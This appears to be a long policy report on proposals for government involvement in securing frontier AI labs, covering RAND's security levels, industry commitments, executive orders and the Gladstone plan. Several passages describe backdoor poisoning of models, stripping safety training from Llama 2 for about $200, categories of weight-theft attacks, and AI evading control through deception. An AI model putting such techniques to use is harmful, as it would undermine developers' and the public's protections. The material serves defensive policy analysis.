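# Should governments secure frontier AI labs? Proposals and positions, 2023 to 2026

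## What lab security protects and what role a government can take

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Lab security means protecting their models, methods, staff and buildings against theft and sabotage. Governments mostly leave companies to guard their own trade secrets, but since 2023 researchers, companies, investors and legislators, most of them in the United States, have argued over whether frontier AI should be an exception. They worry chiefly about foreign intelligence services, which ordinary corporate security does not reliably keep out. They disagree over whether the state should help the labs, set conditions for them, compel them or stay away.

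### What a thief can take

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers produce them by running vast amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the numbers until the model performs well. The result is a file, terabytes in size for a leading model, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the policy research institute RAND (2024) explained that a stolen copy of a model's weights is worth so much because the weights are the product of the developer's chips, data and engineering improvements. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone building such a model without stealing it would need the same inputs. A thief needs only the architecture, which is the model's layout before training, and computing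 power to run the model. A skilled person may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

The models that lab security protects have since become more expensive to develop. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which the cost of a final training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On the longer trend, single runs pass a billion dollars by 2027. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

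Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of that research and can adapt it, but does not get the know-how to build the next model.

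That know-how is itself a target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Through such advances, the computing power that a language model needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Stealing this method before it was published would not have given a spy's employer a model to run, but an employer that already had chips, data and engineers could have used it to improve every model it trained afterwards. How much stolen know-how would save is uncertain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier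 to spend less on experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but only one of the two Chinese companies they examined fitted this prediction.

For the defender, the main difference between model weights and training methods is size. If a lab limits data leaving its weight store to 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte of weights takes about 116 days to copy out. A new training method may fit in a few sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop pointed out that someone could give one away in conversation at a party.

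Most proposals put less emphasis on protecting training data. RAND left it out of the 2024 analysis partly because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so never had exclusive control of it. Data for the later stages of training is more often private. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training its own model on answers from the public service. Some developers also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Security can no longer keep those weights from others, but it can still protect the company's unreleased models and methods.

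### Outsiders, insiders and saboteurs

An outsider must first gain access, through a software flaw, a stolen password, a compromised supplier or a physical break-in, while an insider already has it. The two threats overlap, because an intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee or get its own agent hired. Defenses against outsiders do little to stop a researcher who already has access, so a lab also has to limit who can access the model weights and what any one person can do alone.

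Unlike both kinds of theft, sabotage doesn't require taking anything out of the lab. Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). Theft breaches confidentiality. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) deals with integrity, and separates degrading a model, which ordinary performance tests tend to reveal, from planting hidden behaviour in it. For example, a coding model might write subtly insecure software only when it recognises an American government project.

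Outsiders can attempt this without breaking in, by posting poisoned text where a developer will later collect it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An insider can choose the poisoned data far more precisely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that an AI model could also corrupt the training of its successors. The urgency is debatable. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to try to degrade models at present capability levels, but they expect that to change and so recommend preparing early.

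The defences differ too. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights but doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets different requirements for buildings depending on whether a lab fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of methods.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

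Most of the debate uses two scales from RAND's 2024 study, which rank attacks by operational capacity (OC) and defences by security level (SL). The levels correspond, so a lab at SL3 should withstand attacks up to OC3. The budget given for each OC level is the upper limit for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Resources for one operation | What the matching SL should do |
|---|---|---|---|
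| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely thwart these attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely thwart most of them |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Likely thwart them |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Likely thwart most of them |
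| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | Plausibly thwart most of them |

The wording weakens at the top. Even SL5 is a plausible claim to stop most such operations, and no level comes with a guarantee.

RAND listed sample measures for each level. At SL1 a lab uses multifactor authentication, so that a stolen password alone does not open an account. By SL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. At SL5 the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for a non-profit task force that draws on the labs' security staff, add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosure. This limit should hold even if every other protection fails.

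RAND's levels are based on interviews and expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the upper two than about the lower ones. The levels are still useful for comparing labs' promises. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but it excludes novel chains of attack. That puts it around level 3 on RAND's scale, well short of protection against a state that specifically targets Anthropic.

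A security level is also informative only if it specifies which asset it protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep a separate scale for insights, and note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, because higher levels place more restrictions on staff. Level 5 for insights includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, which few researchers would accept.

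In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. The task force wants labs to be able to adopt it by 2028 or 2029, and started with buildings and hardware because those take years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models that has one-way data links and could be built today with proven technology. The facility's fixed software and limited connections suit national security work better than a mass-market chatbot.

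### What happens to a company that declines?

Some of what the upper levels require is hard for a company to buy. Thiergart and colleagues offer their five-tier scheme for vetting staff as the nearest private substitute for government clearances, but do not claim to know whether it is good enough. RAND, too, expected SL5 to require help from the national security agencies. That is a reason for some government involvement, but it does not determine what kind, and the proposals differ on this. One can sort nearly all of them by what happens to a company that declines.

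| Role | What the government does | What happens to a company that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Enforces ordinary law and leaves security to companies | It has nothing to decline |
| Partnership | Offers intelligence, vetting, testing or standards | It goes without the help |
| Procurement condition | Buys only from companies that meet a security requirement | It loses the government as a customer |
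| Mandate | Imposes a legal duty to meet security requirements | It faces a penalty, such as a fine or an order to stop |
| Government-run project | Directs development of the most advanced AI in secured facilities | It has no part in that work, or loses control of it |

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents for their four models and found that American industry already has several of these arrangements. Nuclear power plants operate under a mandate. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, binds only the firms that want agencies as customers. The payment card industry writes and enforces its own security standard, which counts here as laissez-faire, however strict it is, because the state has no special part in it.

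A hypothetical bill, the Frontier Shield Act, would order the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity for the US government, to attack the networks of any willing developer once a year and report the vulnerabilities it finds. Although the bill would be binding law, it proposes a partnership, because it binds only the agency and developers can refuse the test without penalty.

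Suppose the Commerce Department issues a "voluntary security code" and fines any company without a certificate under the code $1 million for each day it trains a model above a certain size. The code is then a mandate, despite its title. If the fine were replaced with a rule that federal agencies may not buy from uncertified companies, the code would be a procurement condition.

The test works less well in some cases. A firm that depends on defence contracts cannot realistically refuse a procurement condition, so for that firm the condition works much like a mandate. Companies might join a government-run project willingly, so the better question there is who directs the work. The government's role also does not determine the security level. Congress could mandate SL2, which is mostly current good practice, and a partnership with no penalties could aim for SL5.

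### Testing and export controls

Many policy documents ask for lab security together with pre-release testing and chip export controls. Pre-release testing examines what a model can do before customers get it, for instance whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Chip export controls restrict which countries can obtain the advanced processors that train and run models. Lab security controls who can access the model and the methods behind it.

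Lab security and model safety can fail separately. A model that passes every safety test can still be stolen, and a lab with perfect security can still sell a dangerous model. Theft and export controls, however, affect each other. A country short of chips gains a lot from stolen weights because the developer has already done the training, but it still needs chips to run the model for many users. If it steals only technical insights, it needs chips for training as well.

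*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, bundles lab security with other measures. Companies would tell the government how they protect their weights and training process, and would give notice of large training runs. It says the authorities should halt any run that breaks set standards. Auditors would watch the biggest data centres, partly to show that nobody had diverted export-controlled chips. Only the reporting on protection is lab security in the sense used here. The sorting test applies only to that part, since a bill can make testing compulsory and leave security to the companies.

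### The parties

The main divide among developers is between those that keep their weights closed and those that publish them. Investors and trade associations speak for the industry and for start-ups. Think tanks such as RAND and non-profits such as the SL5 Task Force write much of the technical detail. Individuals, some of them former lab employees, have also published influential proposals. In Washington, the main actors are the White House, Congress, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department. Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

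## 2023: voluntary commitments and the first calls for government help

In March 2023 Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, warned a Senate committee that commercial firms were driving AI development and often fell outside the country's national security frameworks. A company that trained a language model could mostly decide for itself who had access to its work, whereas a company that builds fighter jets must follow government rules on who may see the plans. In his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Matheny also noted that the expertise needed to assess the technology was concentrated in the private sector. That same month, someone leaked the weights of Llama, Meta's language model.

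### Promises about model weights

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment*, 2023). The third of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies promised to treat these weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

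The promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the document lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those already available. Read literally, the promise did not require OpenAI to secure GPT-4's weights. It also did not cover weights that a company chose to publish. The law firm Jones Day reported in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the companies had agreed to release weights only when intended, which still allowed them to release weights to everyone. Meta signed the commitments and published the weights of Llama 2 in the same month.

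The commitments also set no external standard for security. Each company's insider-threat programme had to be consistent with the protection it gave its own most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded those secrets poorly could guard its model weights just as poorly and still comply.

This is the weakest form of partnership on the scale of government roles. The White House brought the companies together and published their promises, but the document included no offer of intelligence, staff vetting or security testing in return, and no penalty for a company that refused to sign or signed and did nothing. The Biden administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Other developers never made a comparable promise. According to the *International AI Safety Report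 2026* (2026), some still had no public security commitments.

### What Anthropic asked of government

Anthropic said in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that it had lobbied for the July commitments, but it also wanted something stricter. Four days after the White House event, the company published *Frontier Model Security* (2023), arguing that frontier models needed protection "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", which is a higher standard than treating weights like a valuable trade secret.

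Its main recommendation was two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to a critical system. An engineer who needs access must ask a coworker and give a business reason, and the access lasts for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and thought that even young labs without a large company's resources could manage it. The method works well against a bribed or disgruntled employee who acts alone, but less well against two employees who collude or a hacker who finds a flaw that bypasses the approval step.

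Anthropic also recommended two existing sets of practices for building software safely, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Together they create a chain of custody that lets people trace a model in use back to the company that built it. This helps more against tampering than against copying, since documenting a file's history doesn't stop a thief from copying it. Anthropic asked NIST to extend the SSDF to cover model development.

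In the post, Anthropic proposed a role for government that would grow over time. It first wanted a partnership in which the state would treat advanced AI as something like critical infrastructure, perhaps as a special part of the existing IT sector. Labs would share information about threats with government agencies and with each other, as banks already do.

Anthropic also proposed procurement conditions as a near-term measure. It pointed to a 2021 executive order, after which software companies invested heavily in meeting the SSDF's requirements to keep their federal contracts. The same method could reach labs that sold nothing to the government, because many of them trained and ran their models on the servers of cloud companies that had federal contracts. Anthropic expected the effect to resemble regulation of the whole market. That seems plausible for server security, but a cloud company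 has much less control over whom a lab hires or how its researchers share passwords.

Anthropic wrote that "in time it may be appropriate" to use procurement or regulatory powers to require compliance. It named no date, agency or penalty. It was already putting the recommended practices in place, so a rule based on them would have been easier for Anthropic to meet than for a competitor starting from nothing.

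### Disclosure by order and by request

President Joe Biden introduced a compulsory element on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from certain AI companies. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence.

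The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

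Developers had to keep the government informed of:

- the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process from sophisticated threats to its integrity;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the measures that protected them;
- the results of safety tests.

The order therefore covered sabotage as well as theft, while the July commitments' clause on model weights covered only theft and leaks. The order did not require companies to report how they protected their algorithmic insights.

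Biden's executive order required companies to disclose their security measures but set no security standard. A company with poor protection could comply by describing it accurately, and the reporting provision gave the Commerce Department no power to order improvements. In this report's terms, the order mandated reporting but was laissez-faire on security itself. The reports could still have helped officials who wanted to write a standard, by showing what the labs were already doing.

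A separate provision of the order came closer to Anthropic's proposals because it called for guidance, which is a form of partnership. It gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use models.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Congress had not written the reporting duty into law, so he could end it without legislation. Republican opposition was already clear in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz argued that the order let officials monitor every company even considering an advanced model, and that it would discourage innovation and protect established firms.

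The letter also questioned RAND's independence. Cruz cited reporting by Politico that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, particularly for the part of the order that contained the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), which Matheny's RAND colleague Alstott had presented to the Senate. Matheny was also one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. These ties are a reason to check RAND's arguments carefully, but whether the government should know how labs protect their weights is a separate question, which Cruz did not discuss. He objected most strongly to the safety tests, which he saw as a route to censorship.

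Before the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, UK ministers asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies but did not require them to. On 27 October, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain. It includes eight groups of security practices, some more specific than anything in the White House commitments. For example, companies should check the security of their suppliers and track model versions so that they can return to a safe one after an attack. They should also make a board member responsible for security and screen permanent, temporary and contract staff according to the risks of each role.

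The British government stressed that it was not requiring any particular combination of these practices, but it pointed companies to advice from its cybersecurity and protective security agencies, which makes the guidance a partnership. OpenAI said in a statement published before the summit that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone but Microsoft, its technology partner. Anthropic's response, *Security controls including securing model weights*, referred readers to its July post. The public learned only what the companies chose to publish and could not check it, whereas officials would have received a fuller account in private under the American order.

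Britain kept to this approach. Its later code of practice calls for "proportionate protection" of model weights and confidential training data (summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code*, 2025).

### A licence without a security requirement

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a much stronger legal measure in September 2023, but did not aim it at lab security. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, would require companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could also audit the companies.

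The senators' licence conditions would have been mandatory, but none of them mentions protecting weights. A regulator might have decided that risk management included it, or that a theft of weights counted as an adverse incident.

The senators came closer to addressing lab security when they asked Congress to use export controls and sanctions to restrict transfers of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Such laws bind a company that wants to send a model abroad, but don't require it to stop a spy from copying one. The framework itself had no legal force. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

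### RAND's interim report

None of these documents explained how much protection would be enough against a foreign intelligence service. RAND took up that question in an interim report in autumn 2023, and Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published the final study in 2024. The interim report identified about 40 distinct ways to steal weights, and RAND stressed that there was evidence of attackers using them.

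*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang and colleagues, 2024) described a working version of the study, which was based partly on interviews with more than thirty experts. The attack methods it covered included subverting the access control system, getting physically close to the machines, tampering with supplies and infiltrating the staff. Two-party control helps with some of these, but it would not reveal a compromised chip.

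The working version already had the five security levels, and RAND wanted every frontier lab to aim for the highest. A lab at that level would isolate its weights from outside networks and let staff access them only from inside a SCIF, a room built to government specifications for handling secret information. It would also vet every piece of hardware that handled the weights and regularly hire experts to try to steal them. RAND already expected labs to need the security agencies' help with this, which points towards partnership. The working version described a system at the top level as "likely" to thwart most top-priority attacks by the most capable states, but the final report changed this to "plausibly".

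Anthropic had set itself a lower target in September 2023. According to Metta and colleagues, its policy for the next tier of dangerous models was that criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states should not be able to steal them "without significant expense". That expense may not be much of an obstacle for a government at the top of RAND's scale. Metta and colleagues suggested that companies write RAND's levels into their own policies, so that a lab would have to reach, for example, level 4 before training a model in that tier.

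### The harms they cited

The July commitments gave two reasons for guarding weights. The introduction cited preventing misuse, reducing risks to society and protecting national security, but the clause on weights treated them as valuable company property. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said people often assumed the second reason was the real one. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he said the company cared much more about keeping the technology from criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and estimated that protecting the weights file took up almost half of his working time. The distinction matters for policy because a company bears much of the loss when its property is stolen, and so has a reason to prevent theft, but if a stolen model helps someone attack the public, most of the harm falls on other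 people.

Biden's order was the most specific about such attacks. Its definition of a dual-use model gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

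There was a practical reason for ignoring the safeguards, since anyone who stole a closed model could try to remove them. Metta and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rented a single processor for about $200 and stripped the safety training from Llama 2, which then readily answered a request for help with poisoning salad bars. The British guidance also warned that a thief might take a model before its developer had applied important safeguards.

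The experiment showed that safeguards were easy to remove, but not that the models of 2023 could do much damage without them. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told VentureBeat that he was not worried about current models. He thought it plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, for instance because someone could misuse them to develop biological weapons, and that labs were not on track to protect them by then. The case for acting in 2023 therefore rested on a forecast and on the observation that good security takes a long time to build.

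Critics questioned how much harm a leak would add. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton argued that there was little evidence that models with published weights created more risk than closed models or older technology. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, said that it was "too late" to worry about leaks because the open-source community knew how to train models and was catching up quickly. If that were true, a thief would gain little, but only while the best published models were close to the best secret ones. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day were not the main danger, but was concerned about more advanced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though a competent intelligence service would try to keep one hidden.

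The 2023 documents made little mention of rivalry with China, which later became a leading argument for lab security. Blumenthal and Hawley named China and Russia in their passage on export controls. Neither the July commitments nor Anthropic's post named any country, and the reporting duty in Biden's order referred only to "sophisticated threats".

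## Early 2024: the RAND and Gladstone reports

Two reports in the first half of 2024 started from the danger that a foreign state would steal an American lab's most advanced model, but they gave the government very different roles. Gladstone AI, a small firm working for the State Department, proposed a regulator that could refuse developers a licence, backed by criminal penalties. RAND's final study of model weights explained how thefts happen and how labs could prevent them, but left open whether anyone should force the labs to act. Four senators and OpenAI also published proposals that spring.

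### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND needed a list of attacks to work out what each security level should stop. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) searched academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and the press, and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had worked for such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the interviewees therefore had experience inside frontier AI companies, which helps in judging what a lab can realistically do but also means that much of the evidence came from the companies that strict rules would bind.

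RAND listed a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The list has 38 methods in nine categories. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category (number of methods) | Example | Amateurs (OC1) | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | States, standard operations (OC4) | States, top-priority operations (OC5) |
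|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a software flaw that nobody has reported | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Undermining access controls (4) | Exploiting weak encryption or authentication | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
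| AI-specific attacks (5) | Distillation | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Reaching protected data or networks (3) | Getting into a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with equipment or services the lab uses | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
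| Human intelligence (5) | Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These figures are the chances that one operation gets an attacker closer to the weights, usually at an average technology company with level 1 security. They are not the chances of stealing the weights, which may take several such steps in a row, though a thief can also try many times. They are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

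Some methods are realistic only for states. Nine of the 38 have at most a 20% chance of success for any attacker below OC4 but a better chance for a state. In the study's text, the number is given as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. A lab that prepares only for criminals would have little reason to guard against these methods, which include placing an agent among its new hires.

Some experts thought that the measures at SL3 would already keep out every attacker, in which case labs don't need the expensive upper levels or much government help. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If so, SL5 might cost a great deal and still fail. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states never become public. That would explain why public evidence is thin, but outsiders cannot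 check the claim.

### What labs could do alone

Nevo and colleagues gave developers eight urgent priorities and thought that most were feasible within about a year:

- write a security plan focused on theft of the weights;
- keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with access;
- harden the software through which people use the weights;
- run programmes to detect insider threats;
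- build several layers of defence, in case one fails;
- pay outside experts to attack the lab as a real adversary would;
- adopt confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it.

Under the fourth priority, a lab might let researchers work with weights they cannot easily copy. In one of RAND's designs for SL3, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but each can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. One researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND suggested limiting this access to around 50 accounts, which would need 20 months if all 50 worked together. A compressed or partial copy might still be useful, so RAND advised labs to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the 50 accounts would need at most two months, so RAND wanted limits well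 below what the full file size suggests.

Higher security levels require more staff and make work less convenient. At SL3 the security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4 it has about 100 people and can veto decisions about products and working conditions that would weaken security. The experts argued most about measures that would slow research or make collaboration harder.

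### What SL5 would need from government

RAND thought that developing and deploying the defences needed against the most capable states might take five years. It was also unclear whether anyone would do so without being asked. Labs would probably need the national security community's help in several ways:

- recommending or developing trustworthy software, and providing a short list of trusted hardware suppliers;
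- advising on tamperproof enclosures for the devices that hold the weights;
- supplying the full specifications for protecting top-secret information, which the lab's systems would have to match;
- giving counterintelligence support to senior staff and people who handle sensitive material.

RAND did not think a lab would need government accreditation. Everything on the list is help a company could decline, so it amounts to a partnership.

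OpenAI had already described some of the same technical needs on 3 May, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). Its first request was for confidential computing on AI chips, which would keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip and allow only authorised chips to decrypt them. OpenAI noted that the technology was still new and that earlier versions for ordinary processors had contained flaws. RAND's experts also strongly supported confidential computing, but RAND warned that the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

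OpenAI's other five measures were:

- isolating networks, and keeping cloud companies' engineers away from the weights;
- stronger data centre security, perhaps with remote "kill switches" that cut off a site or wipe its data;
- audits against security standards written for AI;
- using AI to help defenders;
- overlapping defences and continued research on how to break them.

OpenAI was less keen than RAND on completely isolated networks. It called "airgap" an underspecified term, because people benefit from a model mainly by using it online, and preferred flexible isolation that lets the most sensitive systems work offline. This would also be easier for OpenAI because its business is selling online access.

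OpenAI wanted to develop these measures with industry, researchers and government. It expected new security and regulatory standards for AI but did not ask for a legal duty to meet them. Its proposal is therefore also a partnership, in which each lab would decide how much to spend on security.

### Gladstone's plan for a regulator

The State Department had commissioned Gladstone, a four-person firm, in November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The department paid $250,000 for the work, as TheStreet reported in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). The resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drew on conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, safety organisations, security experts and contacts at the labs. Gladstone published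 it on 11 March with a disclaimer that the plan did not represent the government's views.

Harris and colleagues argued that labs were racing to build AI that could outperform people at every economically or strategically important task. Competition pushed labs to spend on capabilities and neglect security, so a foreign state might steal a model and use it as a weapon against the United States. The same pressure made labs more likely to lose control of their own systems. Better protection against theft addresses only the first danger, which is one reason Gladstone asked for much more than lab security.

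In the first one to three years of the plan, the president and federal agencies would set up an AI Observatory to follow the technology, impose interim safeguards on advanced developers, create a task force to oversee them, and control the supply of advanced chips and other inputs. Congress would then create permanent rules. A new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would license the development and deployment of advanced models. New laws would define civil and criminal liability and give officials emergency powers.

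According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), these proposals would give developers a legal duty of care that included safeguarding their weights, so a company that failed to prevent a theft could be sued. Some violations, such as defying an order to stop, would be felonies. In an emergency, officials could suspend licences or halt development across the industry, and companies could later sue for their losses if the order turned out to be unjustified.

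Gladstone measured the safety of such a system by "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. In its example, the rules would make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months, even on worst-case assumptions. But someone who stole a copy of the weights would avoid most of that delay, because they wouldn't have to train the model. The scheme therefore depends on good lab security as well as limits on computing power.

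### Criticism of the evidence and the thresholds

Mowshowitz shared most of Gladstone's concerns but did not think the report would convince an informed sceptic. Its claim that labs were unprepared to control their own systems relied on remarks from three of the roughly 200 people Gladstone had consulted, and those three might have been the most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the interviewees thought their lab was unprepared.

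The evidence on theft was also thin. Mowshowitz knew of no reports of stolen model weights, which he found surprising if labs were so easy to steal from. Possibly nobody had seriously tried yet, perhaps because spies were saving their access for a more valuable model. RAND did not document a state stealing frontier weights either. It had one clear case of a leading model leaking, and arguably a second. Its evidence was still easier to examine, because it published hundreds of examples of attacks on other targets, explained its scoring and reported where its experts disagreed.

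David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" around the issue but also real threats. Common Dreams quoted Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as telling Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the proposal to restrict training.

The plan's illustrative limits on computing power drew the most specific objections. Gladstone sorted models into tiers by the number of operations used to train them:

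- From 10²³ operations, a developer would have to check whether its model scored at least 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. If it did, the model would move up a tier.
- From 10²⁴, a leak of the weights would count as a possible national security risk.
- From 10²⁵, the model would be too dangerous to develop.

GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, had used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the limit for the top tier, so under these figures it would have been too dangerous to build. Mowshowitz thought that the duty to protect weights should start at 10²⁵ at the lowest, and more realistically at 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, and that a ban should start no lower than 10²⁷. The lower limits might push development abroad, though mostly to friendly countries such as Britain.

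Gladstone replied in the comments that the numbers were only examples of how a regulator might calculate consistent thresholds. It said the technology was changing too quickly for it to recommend fixed thresholds, which was also why it wanted to give the regulator broad discretion. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected readers to treat the numbers as proposals anyway, and thought Gladstone should have used figures it would choose itself. If the numbers were only examples, Gladstone was not proposing to outlaw GPT-4, but companies would be unable to predict which models would need a licence.

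One commenter worried that thresholds would be too weak. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would allow increasingly dangerous models. Legal limits on computing power would also give developers a stronger reason to improve those methods.

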